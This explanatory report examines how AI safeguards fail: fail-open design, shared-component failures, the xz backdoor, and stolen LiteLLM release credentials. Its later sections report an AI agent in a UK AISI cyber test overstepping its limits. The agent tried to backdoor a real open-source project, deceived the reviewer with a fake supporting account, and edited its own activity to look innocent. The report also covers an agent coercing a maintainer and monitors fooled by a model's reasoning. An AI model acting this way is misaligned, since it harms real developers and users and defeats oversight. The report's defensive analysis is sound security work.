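The main argument for failing open is availability. Suppose a filter blocks one request in a thousand. If it fails closed during an outage, it turns away 999 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. This is worthwhile only if answering the harmful request would do at least 999 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. That might well not be true of a chatbot that helps people write emails.

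Failing closed can also lead people to remove the safeguard. In 2026, users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported that every command failed in its sandboxed mode on Ubuntu. One asked Google for a supported way to bypass the sandbox. Another got around the problem by giving the agent full access to the computer, and warned in the forum thread *Linux sandbox* that "you're not repairing the sandbox, you're removing it". Wiesen describes how, before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users faced a similar choice between approving nearly every command and granting full access.

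This is a good reason to make sandboxes reliable, but a weak reason to let them fail open silently. The Antigravity user at least knew that the sandbox was gone and could keep passwords off that computer. Someone whose sandbox silently failed to start would have no reason to be careful.

Failing closed makes the most sense when nobody is watching and a mistake would be hard to undo. An agent working overnight on a company's database should stop if its sandbox is missing, since the main harm from stopping is a delayed task. The same goes for tests of a model's hacking abilities, where the test environment may be the only barrier between the model and real systems.

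A content filter on a public chatbot can reasonably fail open if the possible harms are mild and the operator finds out quickly. The operator could also save the unfiltered answers and scan them once the filter recovers. If the same chatbot can issue refunds, its refund tool should still fail closed.

For someone using an agent on a laptop, a fallback is often better than either extreme. The agent could ask for approval before every command until the sandbox works again. People tend to approve such prompts carelessly, so this protects less well than the sandbox, but the user can keep working and knows that something is wrong.

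### Components in series

A safeguard that needs several parts at once is less reliable than any of them. Engineers call this arrangement a series. If five parts each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all five are working is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%.

Over a year, each part is down for about 9 hours, but the safeguard is down for about 44. During those hours, the agent is unavailable if the safeguard fails closed, and runs without the safeguard if it fails open.

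The 99.5% figure assumes that the five parts fail independently. If they all depend on the same data centre and tend to fail together, their downtimes overlap and the safeguard works more of the time, up to 99.9% if they always fail together. Shared causes make backups less useful, because a backup is then more likely to be down when it is needed.

### Layers that share a component

Developers often add a second safeguard in case the first fails. If each fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together only 0.01% of the time.

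Now suppose that both also depend on a shared component that fails with probability *c*, and that each layer fails on its own with probability *p*. Both layers fail if the shared component fails, or if it works but each layer happens to fail anyway. The probability is therefore:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*²

With *p* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.005, the probability of a joint failure is about 0.51%. The shared component makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely, even though that component is more reliable than either layer.

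Improving the layers would barely help. Halving *p* lowers the result from 0.51% to 0.50%, and so does adding a third layer that uses the same component. Halving *c* lowers it to 0.26%.

The difficulty in practice is estimating *c*, because common-cause failures like this one are rare. Karl Fleming, an engineer working on nuclear safety, introduced a simple method in the 1970s, now known as the beta-factor model. Engineers first estimate how often a single part fails, which is much easier to measure. They then estimate what share of those failures would also disable its backup. This share is called beta (β). If each part fails with total probability *q*, the chance that both fail is roughly:

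β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* = 1% and β = 10%, both parts fail about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as independent parts would. Engineers take β from records of past failures or from checklists covering, for example, whether the two parts share a power supply, a design or a maintenance crew. For industrial hardware, they often use values between 1% and 10%.

In the earlier example, each layer fails about 1.5% of the time in total, and the shared component causes a third of those failures. The beta is therefore about 33%, well above the usual range for hardware. That may not be too high for software, because copies of a program have the same bugs and will usually fail on the same input, whereas copies of a pump wear out at different times.

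Writing the second program separately helps, but both programs can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of the same program, which students at two universities had written independently. On a million test inputs, different versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were difficult, and several programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

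### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, made ChatGPT, Claude and many other services unavailable to many users. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

According to Cloudflare's account, the outage began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot detector. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in Cloudflare's newer proxy software, which crashed and returned errors. The bot detector, one of Cloudflare's own safeguards, had in effect failed closed, blocking people as well as bots.

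Cloudflare's older proxy software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marked them all as probable bots. Websites whose owners had already written rules to block bots turned away real visitors, while websites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that some customers bypassed Cloudflare during the outage to get their websites back online. In doing so, they gave up Cloudflare's protection against attacks, much as the Antigravity user gave up the sandbox to get the agent working.

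It is unclear whether the outage affected the AI companies' own content filters. Requests that never reached OpenAI or Anthropic did not need filtering, so the models and their safeguards were probably unavailable together. An outage would be worse if it disabled only a filter or a logging service while the model kept answering. Azure's filter would then let the answers through by default.

### Deliberate attacks

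These calculations treat failures as accidents. A failure rate of 1% is an average over ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the unusual cases in which a safeguard fails and then uses them repeatedly. Once attackers know a reliable way to bypass the safeguard, the failure rate for their attacks is close to 100% until the maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix.

An attacker can also look for a single flaw that defeats several layers. Two filters built on the same library might each catch 99% of ordinary harmful requests, yet both miss any request written to exploit a bug in that library. Multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that such an attack gets past both.

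When a safeguard fails open, attackers can try to cause the failure themselves. If a filter lets prompts through when a check times out, an attacker might overload it or write a prompt that is slow to check. If an administrator sets LiteLLM's `fail_on_error` to false, attachments over 4 MB pass through without a scan, so an attacker could get a malicious file through just by making it larger.

An attacker can also abuse a safeguard that fails closed, by repeatedly triggering it to shut down the service. That may seriously harm a hospital or a bank, but it does not give the attacker the access that the safeguard was meant to block.

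### An agent on a single kernel

Suppose a company runs an agent on a server with three safeguards. A sandbox limits which files the agent can reach, a logger records its commands, and a monitor stops the agent if its commands look dangerous. All three run on the same Linux kernel.

If each of the three safeguards failed 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together once in a million times. If the kernel also failed 0.5% of the time in a way that disabled all three, they would fail together about once in 200 times, which is about 5,000 times as often.

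The effect on the safeguards depends on how the kernel fails. If it crashes, the safeguards stop, but so does the agent, so the system in effect fails closed even though nobody designed it to. If the agent exploits a kernel flaw to gain an administrator's powers, it keeps running and can leave the sandbox, delete the log and shut down the monitor. Only this second kind of failure belongs in *c*. It is probably much rarer than a crash in ordinary use, but a capable model trying to escape, or an attacker who controls the agent, would look for such a flaw.

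Running the monitor and storing the log on another machine removes most of this shared risk. The agent can still stop sending records or send false ones, but it cannot erase records that have already arrived. The second machine can also raise an alarm when the records stop. Without such an alarm, the logger in effect fails open, because the agent keeps working with no record of what it does.

Claude Code's auto mode is partly separated from the user's laptop when a classifier on Anthropic's servers reviews each action. A kernel flaw on the laptop would not affect the classifier. But Claude Code enforces the classifier's verdicts on the laptop, so an agent that had taken over the kernel could run commands without submitting them for review.

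The agent and its reviewer may also have similar blind spots. When Claude Code sends its own review requests, they normally go to Claude Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable, the reviewer is often the same model that is running the session. This fallback allows the review to continue, but a malicious instruction that fooled the agent may be more likely to fool the reviewer too.

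## What happens when maintainers are overworked, and what did the xz backdoor show?

The most widely quoted figures on open-source maintainers' pay and morale come from a 2024 survey of 437 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that sells businesses support for open-source software and pays maintainers to provide it. *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* (Gooding, 2024) reports that 60% of those surveyed were unpaid and 60% had at least considered quitting. According to Tidelift, 48% felt underappreciated. *Many open source maintainers quit* (Lippert) reports that only about 12% could live on their open-source work.

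These numbers have hardly changed. In Tidelift's previous survey, from late 2022 (Grams, *Maintainer burnout is real*), 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The 44% figure from that survey, often repeated in articles about burnout, is only the share who gave burnout as a reason for quitting or considering it. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists competing priorities (54%) and loss of interest (51%) as more common reasons.

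Tidelift also found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. The company had a commercial interest in that result, and well-run projects may simply attract money more easily. Respondents also chose to take part, so the survey cannot show whether the maintainers of any particular component are struggling.

### Three projects that ran short of maintainers

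Ingress NGINX takes requests from the internet and passes each one to the right program in a Kubernetes cluster. For years, one or two developers maintained it in their evenings and weekends. In November 2025, after a planned successor had failed to attract enough help, the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire Ingress NGINX the following March and publish no security fixes after that. Kubernetes' leaders estimated that about half of all cloud-native environments relied on it.

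No public list shows which AI services used Ingress NGINX, but many companies that run their own model server or AI gateway on Kubernetes probably did, because they need a component of this kind. In its default setup, Ingress NGINX could read every password and key stored in the cluster. In March 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that let attackers use this access to take over a whole cluster. Anyone who still runs the software will get no official fix if another such flaw is found.

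External Secrets Operator copies passwords and keys from a company's central store to the programs that need them. An AI gateway is an obvious place to use it because gateways need many keys, though nobody has published figures on how many AI companies use it. In August 2025, the project stopped publishing releases because only one active maintainer was left. It resumed releases later that year after volunteers came forward.

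The third project, libxml2, reads XML and HTML files. AI software often uses it through lxml, a Python library that extracts text from web pages and Word documents, so it probably handles a lot of text on its way to a model. Its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, wrote in June 2025 that he spent several hours a week handling security reports, and that an unpaid volunteer could not keep this up. He stepped down that September, and other developers have since offered to take over.

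External Secrets Operator and libxml2 both found help after their maintainers made the problem public. But a project in this position has to give strangers a lot of trust quickly, with few people left to check their work.

### AI-generated bug reports

AI has added to this load by making it easy to write bug reports that look convincing. The best-known case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices and that coding agents use constantly. In 2019, the curl project began paying people who found security flaws in it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of the reports once described a real flaw, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He ended the payments in January 2026, after the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

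When 15% of the reports sent to curl described a real flaw, its developers had to read about seven to find one, and at 5% they had to read 20. A false report can take hours to rule out, because somebody has to understand the claim and try to reproduce it.

The reports have since improved, but their volume has become a problem. Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that his team used to get two or three a week and now got five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The extra reports help anyone whose sandbox depends on the kernel, as long as developers can fix the flaws faster than attackers find them. A small project that received even a tenth as many correct reports might never catch up.

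AI-written code has been slower to appear in finished software. RedMonk, an analyst firm, looked at about 24,000 changes to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and found proof of AI authorship in only a few dozen. The true number is certainly higher, since many developers don't mention that they used AI. The count also leaves out everything that maintainers read and rejected, which accounts for much of the extra work.

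Many maintainers want contributors to disclose when they have used AI. In an April 2026 survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, over half of respondents wanted this every time, and another 20% wanted it in specific cases. Such a rule helps maintainers decide how carefully to read a change, but it does not protect them from a contributor who intends to deceive them.

### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

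Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with a few others between 2005 and 2008 and kept maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. Nearly every Linux system came to include it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. The engineer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

Jia Tan sent more useful changes over the following months, and Collin accepted several. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was too slow. A month later, another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised and wrote that his resources were too limited. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

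In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until xz had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He reminded the mailing list that nobody paid him. Ens expressed sympathy, told him "its important to be aware of your own limits", and suggested that he hand part of the project to someone else.

The security journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses behind this pressure had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. They were probably fakes, created to get Jia Tan promoted. By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". By December, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and Jia Tan's first release followed in March 2023.

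Jia Tan waited almost another year before adding the backdoor, then hid it in some of xz's test files in February 2024. These files are compressed data that people can't read, so nobody was likely to inspect them closely. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. The downloadable release contained an altered script that was missing from the public source code, and this script inserted the backdoor when a Linux distribution compiled the software.

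The backdoor soon caused error messages in other developers' testing tools. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then released version 5.6.1 on 9 March with an updated backdoor. In late March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the new version. An account named Hans Jansen, which had been silent since sending some changes to xz in 2023, asked Debian to do the same, and more accounts with no other history supported the request.

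Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He was running performance tests on a development version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March, and published his findings the next day.

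By then, the two releases had reached development and test versions of several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most companies run. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name Jia Tan.

### From compression to remote login

The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to other computers, never chose to use the compression library xz. Some Linux distributions had made changes to OpenSSH that connected it to xz.

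1. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts the OpenSSH server and other background services.
2. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified the server so that it told systemd when it was ready. To do this, they made it load systemd's library, libsystemd.
3. libsystemd had other functions too, some of which handled compressed data, so it loaded xz's library, liblzma.
4. A library runs inside the program that loads it, with the same access. The code in liblzma could therefore run inside the OpenSSH server, which has administrator rights.

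The backdoor checked the start of each connection for a hidden message. Anyone who sent the right one could run any command on the computer without logging in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified OpenSSH in this way, so their login servers were not exposed.

Each of these decisions was reasonable by itself, but together they made the security of millions of servers depend on one tired volunteer. A developer had already started to trim libsystemd's dependencies for unrelated reasons, and on 29 February proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. It would have cut the backdoor's path to the SSH server, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attacker hurry.

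The attacker also disabled xz's own sandbox, which used Landlock, the kernel feature that Cursor uses to confine its agent. On 28 February, Jia Tan added a small typo to the test that checks whether a computer supports Landlock. The typo made the test always fail, so anyone who compiled xz got a version without the sandbox and saw nothing wrong. This change affected only the xz command and played no part in the login backdoor. Its purpose is still unclear.

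Three weeks later, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a co-maintainer of the copy of xz's code inside the Linux kernel. He seems to have been updating old contact details in good faith. If nobody had found the backdoor, Jia Tan would have had an official role in the kernel, which enforces most agents' sandboxes on Linux.

### Do the same conditions hold beneath AI safeguards?

Socat is the component of Claude Code's sandbox that looks most like xz did in 2021. It is an old, stable tool that depends largely on one man, and few of its users think about it. An attacker who took it over would have the user's full access to the computer through any copy running outside the sandbox. There is no sign that its author, Gerhard Rieger, is overworked or that anyone has put pressure on him, but there was also little public sign of trouble at xz until strangers began to complain.

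spaCy also depends heavily on one developer. However, a company owns it, and one of the company's founders works on the code, so a stranger could not easily talk anyone into giving up control.

Bubblewrap is in a better position because several people maintain it, and at least one of them works for a company with a business interest in Linux. Its code is also short enough for an outsider to read in a few days. But a malicious maintainer could do harm without a long chain of dependencies, because bubblewrap builds the sandbox itself.

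The kernel features each have few maintainers, but they would be hard to take over the way xz was. Developers propose changes on public mailing lists, and a change to Landlock normally has to pass through Mickaël Salaün and then Linus Torvalds, who runs the kernel project. Most of the people involved have employers who know their identities. The main danger is that a patient attacker earns a trusted position over several years, as Jia Tan had nearly done.

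Nobody can become a maintainer of Apple's Seatbelt by sending helpful changes, because Apple doesn't accept them. An attacker would have to get a job at Apple or recruit someone who already works there. This is probably harder, but outsiders would have much less chance of noticing a backdoor. Freund could trace a slow login to its cause partly because he could read the source code of everything involved.

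The only xz files that reviewers couldn't read were test files. Many AI libraries come with model weights, which reviewers can't read either. Weights don't normally run as code, but an attacker has plenty of places in them to hide something that a small script could later extract.

### Would newer defences have caught it?

Many of the security measures software registries have introduced in recent years protect against stolen passwords and keys. They would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Collin had given Jia Tan the right to publish releases.

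| Defence | Would it have caught the xz backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Two-factor login, or publishing without stored passwords | No. Jia Tan logged in legitimately |
| Signed releases | No. Jia Tan was entitled to sign them |
| Compiling the same source on two machines and comparing the results | No. Both machines would have added the backdoor |
| Compiling from the public source code instead of the release file | Probably, since the altered script was only in the release file |
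| A record showing which public source code a release came from | Possibly, if someone had checked the release against it |
| A second person's approval for each release | Possibly, but Collin was the only other maintainer |
| Loading fewer libraries into the login server | Yes, for this route |
| Waiting two weeks before installing a new release | No. The backdoor went unnoticed for 33 days |

Arch Linux began compiling xz from its public source code on the day Freund reported the backdoor. If every distribution did this, an attacker would have to put the malicious script where any developer could read it. That would make an attack harder, though the xz test files were public for a month and nobody questioned them.

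OpenSSH's developers removed the original reason for the dependency in July 2024, when they gave their server its own short piece of code for notifying systemd, so distributions no longer need libsystemd for this. Developers of AI safeguards could learn the most from this change, because an attacker can't use a library to take over a program that doesn't load it, even if nobody ever detects the attacker.

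None of these measures gives an overworked maintainer more time, and the attack began with Collin's lack of time. In April 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned maintainers about friendly but persistent strangers who ask for more control. Both foundations had received suspicious messages of this kind. The warning may help maintainers recognise the pattern, but those who badly need help still have to accept it from someone.

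### The July 2026 incident

Jia Tan needed more than two years and several invented supporters to get malicious code into xz. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AISI was testing tried something similar in 34 hours. The agent was running on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work that is available only to selected customers.

AISI had given several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated company network. As in Anthropic's tests, the testers had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. They had also allowed internet access so that the models could download tools.

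The agent searched online for anything connected to the exercise and found two real developers who had nothing to do with it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent then planned to add malicious code to one developer's software and wait for a machine in the simulated network to install the update. The plan could not have worked, because no machine in the exercise used that software, but real users who later downloaded the program could have installed the malicious code.

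Like Jia Tan, the agent hid malicious code alongside something useful, in this case a working bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the hidden code and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) identified him and found archived copies of the exchange. Demir had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to so he could improve his CV.

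The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and urge the maintainer to accept the change. When people objected, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code, and it confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

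On 28 July, AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigation found no resulting harm in the real world, but acknowledges that the margin for avoiding harm was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

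The agent did not break out of its sandbox or try to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer allows internet access by default in cyber tests.

### How unusual was the agent's behaviour?

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions beyond the intended scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's campaign, so the total overstates the number of separate attacks.

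The design of the exercise partly caused this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the problem look unsolvable within the rules, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the summary it used to track its work. Each piece indicated that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue from there in a simulation with no internet access.

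Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. In normal use, such an instruction would come from the user or the developer and might have more effect.

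The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning, meaning that the model found bad arguments for what it was already doing. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called `CLAUDE.md`. These files give instructions to Claude Code, so their presence is equally consistent with a human maintainer who uses a coding agent. Maintainers who use AI to keep up with their work could therefore look less real to an attacking agent.

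Other models had the same problem. Six of the seven tested this way, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which could explain part of the improvement. These tests were all simulations built from one incident, so the results do not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

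These findings also affect safeguards that read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. If the model writes that its target is simulated, a monitor may accept the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's earlier incidents.

### What agents change for maintainers

Other AI agents have already approached maintainers outside tests. An agent using the name Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers accepted several of the changes, including some to widely used JavaScript tools, without knowing that an AI had written them. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer its services.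 There is no evidence that any of its code was malicious, but it built a record of accepted work far faster than Jia Tan did.

Pressure on maintainers can also come from AI agents. When a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. Kumar and Ens put similar pressure on Collin, but a person had to write each of their emails.

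The July agent was worse at this than Jia Tan. It arrived with no history and argued with the first person who objected, which drew attention to the code. A more patient agent could spend a year making honest improvements first. Test runs are much too short for that, but AISI found that one agent had left public messages telling others working on the same exercise how to reuse its accounts. Later agents followed the instructions, so a long campaign might not need a single agent that runs for a year.

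Agents can help maintainers as well. Claude helped Demir confirm his suspicion, and a project with one volunteer could have a model read every proposed change and every release file. Such a review might have caught the difference between xz's public source code and its release. It would not have shown Collin whether to trust Jia Tan, whose changes were harmless for most of the two years they worked together.

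## How have attackers used stolen release credentials against AI software?

In 2026, attackers twice stole the credentials used to publish the AI gateway LiteLLM. This immediately gave them the power to publish releases, which Jia Tan had spent well over a year earning in the xz project. Both thefts led to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services the victims already trust.

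LiteLLM is an attractive target because it connects to more than 100 models and is widely used. The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it has data on (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026).

### March 2026: the security scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used a hijacked service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Projects that specified an older version by its label could therefore get the malicious one.

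LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline to check its own software. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, gave three reasons why a scanner could reach the publishing credentials:

1. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment.
2. LiteLLM kept long-lived publishing credentials in that environment.
3. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, meaning it had not fixed the exact version to use, so the pipeline could pick up the malicious release automatically.

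The scanner did not need those credentials to work. LiteLLM had added it to make releases safer, but it also gave attackers another program they could use to compromise the pipeline.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon after. They appear to have bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline by uploading the files directly. LiteLLM found nothing malicious in its main source code, so anyone who reviewed only that code would have missed the attack. The official Docker image was also clean because it used pinned dependencies.

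According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched infected computers for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables. Companies often keep their keys for AI models in environment variables.

As with xz, a user found the malware because it slowed down a computer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that a mistake in the code made the malware start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings through the company FutureSearch, which reported the package to PyPI. If the attackers had tested their code more carefully, the package might have stayed online much longer.

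Users who looked for advice on LiteLLM's GitHub page could have been misled. By 13:03 UTC, the owner's account had closed the public warning as "not planned" and hundreds of bots had filled the discussion with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's account too.

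### How many organisations did the March attack expose?

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which stops new installations. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says two hours or more. LiteLLM's figure is probably better because it worked with PyPI on the removal, though it has a reason to prefer the shorter one. It still advises anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC that day to check their version.

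A malicious package can do harm even if it is online for only 40 minutes. The security company G DATA (2026) compares the LiteLLM attack with one of Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents, in which a Claude model placed a malicious package on PyPI. That package infected 15 systems in less than an hour online, although it was far less popular than LiteLLM.

Sonatype estimates that people and automated systems download LiteLLM about three million times a day. That rate equals about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 250,000 in two hours. These figures include downloads of older, clean versions, so they are not estimates of infections. A single build server may also download the same package hundreds of times, so the figures can't be used to count users.

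A much larger estimate of the damage appeared in August. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Exposure does not establish that attackers stole or used the credentials. According to G DATA, the names of the affected companies became known only that month, through a report by the security company CloudSEK.

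Some of these companies may therefore have gone five months without knowing that they needed to replace their keys. G DATA warns that criminals may hold stolen credentials for a long time before using them.

TeamPCP probably did not set out to attack AI companies. Trend Micro, another security company, traced the campaign through five software distribution services and concluded that the group reached LiteLLM through developer tools it had already compromised. LiteLLM was unusually valuable to the attackers because of the keys it collects. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to the group.

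### October 2026: a key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the steps of its pipeline and began signing its Docker images. These changes did not prevent a second attack, which used a different weakness.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's incident report, describes what happened next.

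On 10 October, an unknown attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system held a GitHub access token because its agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, although LiteLLM could have given the agents a separate account with few permissions. The attacker therefore gained control of every repository. Within hours, the attacker had also stolen tokens from two engineers who could approve changes.

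The attacker then waited 11 days. On 21 October, they tried to make the release pipeline fetch malicious code from another repository, but strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker used the owner's token to switch those rules off. This was more likely to attract attention, but it was the middle of the night in California.

LiteLLM normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and an account tied to a physical device in the office to approve it. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the approval requirement to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used tokens stolen from two engineers, one for each step.

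Restoring the stricter rule would not necessarily have stopped the attack, because, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge, the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule entirely. They believe the attacker used the two engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The relaxed rule therefore made it easier to hide an attack that the owner's token already made possible.

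| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker disables protections and alters the pipeline |
| About 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images appear |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
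| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

Most of these times come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. General labels such as `latest` also pointed to the malicious images, so a company could have downloaded one without asking for version 1.107.0.

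Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). If LiteLLM still had three million downloads a day in October, those would be a little under a quarter of the downloads expected in the same period. Most of the rest were probably of older versions.

The two attacks defeated different defences. In March, a careful user could have detected the attack by comparing the package on PyPI with LiteLLM's source code. In October, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a valid signature showed only that the pipeline had produced it. The October attack also included the official Docker images, which had been a safe alternative in March. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected in October.

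Since mid-November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored signing key. Attackers now have one less secret to steal, but the change probably would not have stopped an attacker who could make the pipeline sign releases for them. The security company Trail of Bits has reviewed LiteLLM's code in a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM is publishing the resulting fixes over several weeks.

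### What the attackers did with the keys

The October malware took a wider range of secrets than LiteLLM had listed in March, including passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI coding tools. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it also copied the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) also lists AI provider keys among the targets.

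Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models the logins gave access to. Martin reports that Wiz recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models through a stolen account and leave its owner with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

Other consequences may be worse than the bill. Providers often enforce their rules by suspending accounts, so a banned user with someone else's key can start again on an account with no record of violations. If the provider notices the misuse, it may well cut off the victim, and the victim's own products then stop working.

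A thief with the provider keys can also send requests straight to the provider and avoid every guardrail in the gateway. The provider's own filters still apply, but the company's rules about personal data or forbidden topics do not.

Giving each program its own provider keys would limit what one theft could expose. But a company with 50 programs would have keys in 50 places, many of them poorly protected, and would need much longer to replace them all. A gateway is still a reasonable choice if each key has a spending limit and the company can replace all of them quickly. Keys are easy to miss, as LiteLLM's own forgotten master key shows.

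Keys can also leak without an attack. Six days before the March releases, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy keys into its logs when a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request in its result. Anyone with access to the logs could then see the keys. The guardrail could still block bad requests, but running it created another place where credentials could be stolen.

### Did anyone alter a guardrail?

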